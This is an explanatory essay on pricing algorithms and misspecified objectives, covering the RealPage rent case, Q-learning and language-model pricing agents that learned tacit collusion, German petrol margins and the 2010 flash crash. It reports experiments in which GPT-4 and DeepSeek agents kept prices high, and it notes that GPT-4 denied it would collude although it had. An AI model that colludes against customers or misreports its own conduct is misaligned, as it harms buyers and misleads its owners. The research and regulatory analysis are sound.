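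For 2009 to 2017, a model in which users of the same program maximised their joint profits fitted the data better than one in which they priced independently. There was no significant sign of coordination between YieldStar users and LRO users. For the period after RealPage bought LRO, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all RealPage customers from competition. This may be because RealPage seems to have kept the two programs separate at first.

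Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month, or 1.4%, to the average rent charged by landlords using pricing software in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year. By "coordination" they mean only that rents looked as if landlords were maximising joint profits. They had no access to the software and could not tell how this came about.

### Why the White House estimate is higher

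The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination between landlords cost tenants $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The estimate assumes that landlords coordinated, citing earlier work by Calder-Wang and Kim, so it is not additional evidence that they did.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) explains the method. The council used a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, in which a 1% rise in rent reduced demand by 4.79% for a single building and by 1.93% for all the buildings together. For a group of landlords using the same program, it chose a figure between these two based on the group's market share, which gives 4.08% for a 25% share. The standard formula divides one by this figure to get a seller's mark-up as a fraction of the price. The mark-up is 20.9% for a landlord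 pricing alone (1/4.79) and 24.5% for the group (1/4.08). The difference is 3.7% of rent, close to the council's average.

The 2026 version of the study revised the two figures to 3.26 and 1.30. Using these in the same simplified calculation raises the difference to 5.4%, so the revision cannot explain why the council's estimate is so much higher than $25. The council also used 2023 rents and city-wide averages, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim modelled which apartments tenants would choose instead. Their estimate is better supported, at least for 2019. Both estimates exclude any rent increase by landlords who did not use the software but could charge more because their competitors did. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

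The effect may be only $25 because the buildings are nearly full. An article in PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, points out that a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival. Such buildings put little pressure on each other's rents to begin with, so their landlords gain little by coordinating.

*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a newer study still in preliminary draft, examines whether the increase came from collusion at all. It tries to separate a "collusion effect" from an "information effect", in which pooled data change rents even though each landlord still pursues its own profit. The ten invented landlords arguably illustrate the information effect, because each earned more by following the recommendation. Their tenants pay an extra $100 a month under either explanation,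 though the distinction matters in court.

### Whose goal was defeated

The landlords appear to have got what they paid for. RealPage's customers renewed at an average rate of 96.5% in 2019, which would be unlikely if the software worked against them. There is little sign of goal divergence between the software and the landlords. The conflict is with tenants, who bore the cost and had no say in the objective, and with competition law.

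The engineers' intentions are less clear. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest several ways the program could have arrived at rents that maximised landlords' joint profits. Someone may have programmed it to do so, a statistical error may have made tenants look less sensitive to price than they were, or the program may have ignored how competitors would respond. In the last two cases, RealPage could have raised rents above the competitive level by mistake, but its customers would have profited from the mistake and had little reason to report it.

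### The settlement and what it leaves in place

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. The department received eight public comments and left the terms unchanged, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved them in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

The Justice Department distinguishes between running the software and training its models. When the software calculates a rent, it may no longer use competing landlords' private data, with narrow exceptions. For example, if a landlord has too little history, the software can use data from a building in another metropolitan area. RealPage may still train its models on private data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The existing models cannot estimate effects for areas smaller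 than a state, so they cannot learn how tenants behave in one city.

Other terms deal with the features that favoured rent increases. If recommendations can exceed the ceiling by some percentage, they must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage, which the landlord must choose. Landlords must set their own conditions for auto-accept, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting its recommendations. The company had to stop surveying landlords for private data and hosting discussions of pricing strategy. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts seven years unless the department ends it early.

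The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* dismissed the federal case as "much ado about nothing" and told landlords to carry on mostly as usual. RealPage said that the settlement formalised changes it had "already made or planned". A company under investigation has good reason to change its product before a court orders it to, so this doesn't show that the terms are weak. In the invented example, losing access to the neighbours' renewal offers would remove the main reason for recommending $1,600.

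However, competing landlords can all keep using the same software. If the higher rents came from a statistical error or from a model that ignored competitors' responses, restricting the use of current data might not lower them. Taft is therefore too dismissive of the terms but could still be right about rents.

Abbott (2025), in *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements*, worries instead that such cases will discourage companies from using efficient pricing tools. The lower rents of 2009 partly support this view. But the settlement still lets landlords use their own data when setting rents, so much of the benefit of reacting quickly to demand should remain.

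### Landlords, remaining suits and new laws

Landlords have also settled. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, reached a deal with the Justice Department in August 2025, and agreed to pay $50 million to tenants in a class action and $7 million to nine states. A judge had entered a final judgment against Blackstone's LivCor by July 2026, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). Willow Bridge settled with the department that month.

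The tenants' class action in Tennessee ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which the court approved in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, a period of just over seven years. At the rate Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019, the sum equals about three and a half months of the extra rent. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether they had broken the law.

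Some states are still suing. In July 2026 the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. They could not claim damages for residents, because the class settlements already covered those claims, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords in September. Litigation against Yardi, a smaller provider of pricing software, was also continuing in early 2026.

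Legislators have restricted rent-setting software while these cases continue. The governors of California and New York signed laws against it in October 2025, Rico reported, and Philadelphia, Seattle, San Francisco and Minneapolis have also acted against it. Several of the cities have barred landlords from setting rents with such algorithms, while the federal settlement only limits the software's data and features. A rule that covers only rivals' private data would not cover pricing programs that produce high prices without that data.

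## Pricing programs that learn to avoid competition

Sellers can keep prices high without sharing private data or agreeing on anything, if each sees what the others charge and expects them to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Economists call this tacit collusion. In simulations, pricing programs have learned it without being told to, and judging by petrol prices in Germany, something similar may have happened in a real market.

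### Why a seller might not undercut a rival

In a simple model, two sellers each pay 2 for every unit they sell. Their products are similar but not identical, so each sells 10 − 2p + q units, where p is the seller's own price and q is the rival's. If one seller raises its price by 1, it sells two fewer units and its rival sells one more.

A seller that charges p while its rival charges q earns a profit of (p − 2)(10 − 2p + q), which is highest when p = (14 + q)/4. If both sellers follow this rule, they end up charging 14/3, or about 4.67, and earning about 14.2 each. This is the competitive price, because neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone. Any higher price is supracompetitive. The sellers' combined profit is highest when both charge 6 and earn 16 each. But a seller whose rival charges 6 can earn more, for one period, by charging 5.

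| This seller's price | Rival's price | This seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.67 | 4.67 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

Sellers who met only once would therefore end up at 4.67. If they set prices every week, a cut also affects later weeks. Suppose that after any cut both sellers return to 4.67 permanently. The seller who cuts gains 2 this week and loses 1.78 in every week that follows. The discount factor, δ, is the value of next week's profit as a fraction of this week's. Valued this week, the later losses add up to 1.78 × δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Most businesses value next week's profit almost as highly as this week's, so a price of 6 can last.

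The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. Two weeks at 4.67 are enough to deter a price cut if δ is at least about 0.67. One week is too short because the price cutter loses less than it gained from the cut.

For people, the hard part is getting to 6 without discussing it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite early laboratory experiments in which tacit collusion was common between two human sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four or more, though some later experiments found more of it. Competition authorities have been lenient about tacit collusion partly because they consider it so difficult to achieve. Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could do it.

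### How Q-learning works

They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every situation s and every price a it could charge. In the main experiment, the situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. The entry estimates the total profit, with later profits discounted, from charging a now and choosing the best-looking prices afterwards. After each period the program updates a single entry:

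new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation]

The learning rate, α, determines how far one experience moves the estimate. Calvano and colleagues mostly used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95.

With these values, a program in the two-seller market might learn to keep its price at 6. Both sellers charged 6 last period. In the program's table, staying at 6 has a value of 310 and cutting to 5 has a value of 312, so the program cuts. It earns 18 this period, but the rival has usually responded to such cuts with low prices, so the highest entry for the new situation is only 295. The entry for cutting becomes 0.85 × 312 + 0.15 × (18 + 0.95 × 295) = 309.9. This is below 310, so the program will stay at 6 the next time both sellers have charged 6. The program was given no information about price wars, and its table contains only profit estimates.

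The program also tries prices at random, because if it always chose the highest entry, it would never correct errors in the others. It does this constantly at first and less often over time.

### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the joint monopoly price (the equivalent of 6 in the example). This gave 225 possible situations and 3,375 entries in each program's table. The programs had no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

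The researchers measured profits with an index that is 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the joint monopoly level. In the two-seller example, a profit of 15.1 each would score 50%. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, and the average index was between 70% and 90% for every combination. It was 85% in the experiment they examined most closely. The index fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, a slower decline than in experiments with people.

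High profits alone do not establish collusion, because the programs might not have learned that a price cut would be profitable. To test this, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, then let both return to pricing as they had learned to. Where both had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically cost the program that made it 3 to 4% of its discounted profits.

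If the forced cut was small, both programs cut their prices further before prices recovered. This makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as a disturbed system drifting back to its resting point. The programs never learned the permanent punishment of the textbook example. Calvano and colleagues think this is because a random experiment by one program would eventually have triggered it, leaving both stuck at low prices.

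### Poor learning, design and speed

Some apparent collusion between programs is a failure to learn. In an earlier study that Calvano and colleagues discuss, Q-learning programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such programs can neither punish nor be deterred by punishment, so their high prices must have been a mistake. Calvano and colleagues ran the same check on their own programs and got the opposite result. Without memory, the index was only slightly higher than the coarse list of prices would produce by itself, and at a discount factor of 0.35 it was 16%.

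They also calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In about half of the sessions both programs were already playing it, and on average the programs lost only 0.2% of profit by not playing it. This is a good answer to the objection for the main experiment, but a weaker one for a version in which one seller entered and left the market at random. The index there was still a little under 60%, but both programs played best replies in fewer than 10% of sessions, and undercutting was often profitable. Poor learning probably explains some of the high prices in that version.

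The results may also depend on how the programs work. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which minor design choices, such as the rule for experimenting, changed the outcome. Calvano and colleagues found that the index was still 70% when the programs could choose among 100 prices, and above 60% when the options included extra low prices. But in all these variations the competing programs used Q-learning, whereas real competitors may buy quite different software.

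The most practical objection is that Q-learning is very slow. At a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to stabilise. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would need about eight years, and would charge largely random prices for much of the early period. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs finish learning, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. But that training may not fully carry over to unfamiliar rivals. When they paired trained programs with new rivals, the index fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

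### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for evidence of collusion between pricing programs in German petrol prices. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government office, which passes the prices on to apps and websites. The government introduced the rule because it was worried about high prices and tacit collusion, and wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol. The rule also gave pricing software a complete and instant record of every competitor's prices.

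Pricing software that learns became widely available to German stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set prices, a method that two of the four, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The method used four markers: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. The researchers found the week in which each marker changed most sharply, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

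Adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a factor that makes adoption more likely but affects margins only through adoption. They chose the brand headquarters' decision to adopt, since brands have helped their stations pay for new technology before. These decisions were not public either, so the researchers substituted the share of a brand's stations that had adopted.

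Adoption raised margins (the difference between retail and wholesale prices), but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In a summary of the version accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*, Clark and Ershov put the average increase in margins at roughly 15%, and the increase where every local station adopted at almost 40%.

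The size of the effect has varied between versions. An early working paper by Assad and the same colleagues gave 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for two-station areas where both adopted. A draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave 9% and 38%. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a post-publication announcement of a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for areas with two or three stations. The method also changed. The 2021 draft used three markers instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but every version reported no gain for stations without competitors or in two-station areas where only one adopted.

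That pattern is the best evidence in the study, because if the software had merely helped stations predict demand or follow wholesale prices, a station with no competitors should have gained too. Other details in the 2021 draft also fit tacit collusion. When both stations in a pair had adopted the software, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its price rises. Margins began to increase only about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. But the draft's data end in December 2018, so they include only about half a year of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017. The draft put the increase in margins at 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

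The study's weakest point is how the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software. They looked for changes in pricing behaviour, then measured the software's effect on prices. If a brand's headquarters told its stations in 2017 to react faster and aim for higher margins, the researchers could mistake that policy for an effect of software. But it would be harder to explain why such a policy had no effect on stations without competitors.

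Higher margins can also arise without collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) models how pricing algorithms can raise prices without it. The two-seller example can illustrate this. If one seller sets a price first, knowing that the rival's program will immediately choose its best response, the first seller does best to charge 4.86, and the program responds with 4.71. Both prices are above 4.67, although neither seller is punishing the other. In this simple version, however, one fast program is enough to raise prices, whereas in Germany margins did not rise where only one of two stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

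*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the evidence, called the working paper's result a "weak positive" and noted that it was unclear whether the stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov acknowledge the same gap. If neighbouring stations all had the same supplier, its software might have coordinated their prices, as tenants' lawyers say shared rent software has done with rents. If they had different suppliers, the programs must have learned to coordinate through prices alone, the possibility Calvano and colleagues raised. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out by taking a census of petrol-pricing software.

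### Language models as price setters

The objection that pricing programs learn too slowly does not apply to language models, because a company can give one a sentence of instructions and start using it the same day. Delta Air Lines, among others, already uses generative AI to set some fares.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation. One version directed the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and the other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually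 increases sales.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the reminder about undercutting, the average price at the end of the runs was 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the joint monopoly price of about 1.92. The profit-focused version led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues repeated that version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

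The researchers also investigated why prices stayed high. Some of the agents' notes mentioned avoiding a price war, so the researchers returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence such as a warning against "drastic drops", and let it set a new price. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. Both tests deleted the agent's other notes, so the deletion cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. An agent's notes about price wars evidently affect the prices it sets.

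The evidence that the agents punish each other is weaker than for the Q-learning programs. Fish and colleagues found that when one agent lowered its price by 10 cents, its competitor's next price was about 1 cent lower with the profit-focused instructions and 0.2 cents lower with the other instructions. The agents may be avoiding a price war that their competitor was unlikely to start. With the profit-focused instructions, they also sometimes charged more than the monopoly price, which reduces everyone's profit, so part of the overpricing looks like error. Buyers pay more either way, but a competitor should be able to exploit an error more easily. When Fish and colleagues matched an agent with the profit-focused instructions against one reminded about undercutting, the second agent charged less and earned more.

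Telling agents to value early profits more highly did not lower prices, although in theory impatient sellers should find collusion harder to sustain. The average price stayed at 1.69 after a statement was added that sooner was "always preferred" to later, and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes more often than before. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future led the model to consider it more.

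### What happens when the sellers differ

In most of these experiments, the competitors were identical or nearly identical. Keppo and colleagues tested competitors that differed, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model with publicly available weights. They varied patience through the time horizon in each agent's instructions, and information by limiting access to the competitor's past prices.

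| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
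| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience or in the quality of their data, and when a language model was paired with a different kind of algorithm. Theory predicts the first two effects, because an impatient seller gains more from a price cut today than it loses later, and a seller with poor data cannot tell when a competitor has cut its price. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the effect of mixing algorithms could explain why German margins rose only where every station adopted algorithmic pricing.

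A difference in the models' size had almost no effect. The larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one to follow, so unequal technology does not guarantee competition. Prices also did not fall steadily as sellers joined the market, since three sellers charged a higher premium than two. Part of the increase may arise because a third seller can lower the competitive price from which the premium is measured. With five sellers, high prices did not become established during the experiment, though a longer one might have ended differently.

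The result for unequal data conflicts with what happened in one real petrol market. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies an antitrust settlement that cut off one company's access to its rivals' detailed, up-to-the-minute prices while the others kept theirs. Competition weakened and margins rose. The researchers argue that this happened because a company that cannot follow its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own. Taking data away from some sellers can therefore raise or lower prices, depending on how the other sellers respond. Keppo and colleagues see their result as experimental support for the theory behind the RealPage case, but the petrol market is a reason to check what happens to prices after a remedy that cuts off data.

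### Attempts to make the programs compete

The simplest remedy is to tell a language model not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to this instruction. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared such a warning with two stronger measures. Garra first repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got a milder version of their result. With the profit-focused instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the reminder about undercutting, the average price was below the competitive level.

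The warning lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Garra next reduced the agents' profits by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging, given the chance of getting caught. This brought prices under the profit-focused instructions close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller worked best, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for the enlarged market. Random entry also disrupted the Q-learning programs the most.

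Both stronger measures are much easier to apply in a simulation. To calculate damages, a regulator has to know what the competitive price would have been, which the parties to a real case dispute. A regulator also cannot simply add another petrol station to a local market. Garra tested one fairly cheap model, so it is unclear how newer models would respond.

Regulators could instead examine the programs. Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority can demand a company's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which it could never do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest looking for programs that respond to a competitor's price cut with a punishment designed to keep prices high. But firms in ordinary competition also respond with immediate price cuts, so a test would have to include what the program does afterwards. Tests of language models would also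 have to cover their instructions, since a single sentence in the instructions changed prices substantially in experiments by Fish and colleagues.

Even a clear test result might not lead to a penalty. Clark and Ershov say that most countries' competition laws do not prohibit a company from independently adopting pricing software, even if this leads to tacit collusion. Liability generally depends on communication between competitors, and these programs can collude without it.

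### When an unrequested cartel suits the owner

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a program to maximise long-run profit, and it does so by settling into high prices with a competitor's program. Goal misgeneralisation is a poor explanation for this behaviour, because the program increased profit as instructed. Whether its goal diverges from the shopkeeper's depends on what else the shopkeeper wanted.

A pricing program that raises profit by avoiding competition does what a shopkeeper wants if the shopkeeper wants profit by any legal means, and the harm to customers is an externality. But if the shopkeeper wanted to earn more by competing well, the objective "maximise profit" was misspecified, because it left out how the profit should be earned. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant of this second kind, who asks a chatbot beforehand whether it would collude. When they put the question to GPT-4 in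 ChatGPT, the answer was no, although GPT-4 agents had already kept prices high in their experiments. Several such merchants could therefore overcharge their customers while acting in good faith.

In the second case, the program does diverge from what the shopkeeper wanted, but unusually, the shopkeeper profits from it. In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a person keeps a faulty objective in check by noticing what it has harmed and revising it. Here the harm falls on customers, but revising the objective is up to the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper's accounts show only that the software is working, so even a well-meaning owner may never look further.

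Competition authorities are unlikely to accept that excuse indefinitely. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." An owner can learn a good deal without understanding the model, for example by checking whether the program ever undercuts a competitor and what happens to prices when it does.

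Nobody has established what the German station owners knew. According to Clark and Ershov, software suppliers say that a large majority of customers let the programs run without human intervention, so many owners may have had no idea why their margins improved. The suppliers also advertised profit gains similar to the 15% the study found, so the owners can hardly have been surprised that margins rose. Owners who learned that the extra money came from weaker competition and kept the software running would have been in the same position as Korinek and Balwit's developer who reads the study on polarization and changes nothing.

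## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a company's trading program helped to set off the steepest one-hour fall in the history of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The program probably cost the company money, whereas the companies in the rent and petrol cases profited from theirs. The index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, starting at 2:41 p.m. New York time, and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out that no economic or company news could explain such a rapid fall and recovery.

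### A program that sold 9% of the volume

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint reconstruction of the day on 30 September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It starts with a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, that wanted to protect its shares against further losses. Prices had been falling all day, partly because of bad news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. the company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so selling it offsets losses on shares.

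The company left the selling to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The program only kept its share of trading close to this target and did not search for the best way to sell, so it was more like a fixed rule than the optimisers in the other cases. But it used trading volume as a proxy for how many contracts the market could absorb without a large fall in price.

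Selling faster when trading is busy is sensible on an ordinary day, because busy periods usually have more buyers. According to the joint report, the same company had made an earlier sale by combining manual trading with programs that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

### Why volume was a poor proxy

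Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. These resales added to the trading volume, so the program sold more. Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

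An invented example shows how the feedback works. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute, with their purchases and sales in balance, and long-term investors buy another 1,500 a minute from the program. High-frequency traders buy the rest of what the program sells, and each contract they hold changes hands ten times a minute. Total volume each minute is 20,000, plus the program's sales, plus ten times the high-frequency traders' holdings. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, which starts at 20,000.

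| Minute | Program sells | Held by high-frequency traders | Total volume | Program's share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 300 | 24,800 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 2,230 | 1,030 | 32,550 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2,930 | 2,460 | 47,550 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 4,280 | 5,240 | 76,690 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 6,900 | 10,640 | 133,330 | 5.2% |

Volume grows more than fivefold from the first minute to the fifth, but long-term investors still buy only 1,500 contracts a minute. If the program sold a steady 1,800 contracts a minute, high-frequency traders would hold 1,500 contracts after five minutes instead of 10,640.

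A real market would probably have broken down before the fifth minute. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in an article also called *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records of every E-mini trade to measure how much risk such firms would take. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and never more than 6,000 together with slower market makers. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and prices fell much further.

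### The five-second pause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, had a safeguard against cascades of stop orders. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price drops to a certain level, so one sale can trigger the next. If the exchange's computers detected that a cascade would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, they paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

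The pause began at 2:45:28, after the E-mini had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. Prices began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed, and by 2:55 the contract was back at its pre-crash level.

The pause applied only to the futures, and some shares kept falling. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. The only bids left for some sellers were "stub quotes", placeholder bids at absurd prices that nobody expected to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Most securities had returned to normal prices by 3:08.

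The timing suggests that the pause ended the fall, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause of the recovery. A public data feed had been reporting some trades in a large S&P 500 fund later and later, so traders were seeing out-of-date prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery followed at once. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The researchers call this finding tentative, and the pause may have been needed before the feed could be corrected.

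### How much the program contributed

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, objected to the regulators' emphasis on one customer. It said that the customer accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In the invented example, the program's share falls to about 5% even though its sales cause the entire increase in volume. This happens because resales inflate the total and because a program that follows the previous minute's volume lags when volume is growing quickly. A better measure is the gap between what long-term investors sold and what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues put this gap at about 30,000 contracts in the minutes before the crash, and the program had sold about 35,000 by 2:45. If the two periods roughly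 match, the program's sales were large enough to account for the whole gap.

The exchange's second point is stronger. The program sold its first 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly seven minutes, about twice as fast, while prices recovered. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to make prices fall when buyers were present. The program could cause a crash only in a market already short of buyers, though its earlier sales probably helped to drive buyers away.

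Many people blamed high-frequency traders instead. Kirilenko and colleagues identified the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. On the three days before the crash, these accounts tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and this pattern did not change significantly during the crash. A sudden change in their behaviour is therefore unlikely to have caused the crash, so more of the responsibility falls on the program. But selling as prices fall can make the fall worse, even if a firm does so every day. The study also does not independently confirm the joint report, which relied partly on an early version of the study.

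In April 2015 US authorities accused a different trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who worked from London. He had adapted a standard trading program to place four to six very large sell orders just above the market price. According to the CFTC (2015), the program moved these orders whenever the price moved, so that other traders could see them but hardly anyone could buy from them. This practice, called spoofing, makes supply look larger than it is. It exploits traders and programs that use the balance of visible orders to judge what others really want to buy and sell.

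Sarao admitted the charges. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all visible sell orders. The court ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million. In a related criminal case, a court sentenced Sarao in 2020 to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributed the light sentence to "extraordinary cooperation" with the government.

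The mutual fund's program would matter much less if Sarao's orders had caused the crash, but he cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and removing them should have eased the pressure on prices. Aldrich and colleagues also tested whether large imbalances among orders away from the market price predict later price changes, and found little or no relationship. They consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, and find the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They cannot rule out that some programs reacted to Sarao's orders and drove other traders away. The court order says only that Sarao contributed to the imbalance.

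Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third article called *The Flash Crash*, present suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down. Normally, if E-minis become cheaper than the matching shares, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares, which brings buyers from the stock market into the futures market. When this trade broke down, the seller had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone, which they say can be "extremely costly". On this account, the program's flaw was that it kept selling there after arbitrage had stopped bringing in buyers from the stock market.

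Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the program, and outsiders do not know how the other programs in the market worked. The evidence best supports the explanation that traders were already nervous and the program contributed heavily to the crash. Sarao's contribution was smaller and is less certain. The mutual fund company had misspecified the program's objective. The program traded as instructed, but the instructions left out the price, which any seller cares about. The company could have seen the price falling and intervened, but the worst of the fall took less than four minutes.

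### Pauses and price limits since 2010

Regulators extended pauses to individual shares within weeks. From June 2010, exchanges stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. A system called Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace these pauses in 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The SEC also banned stub quotes, a reform CME Group had called for.

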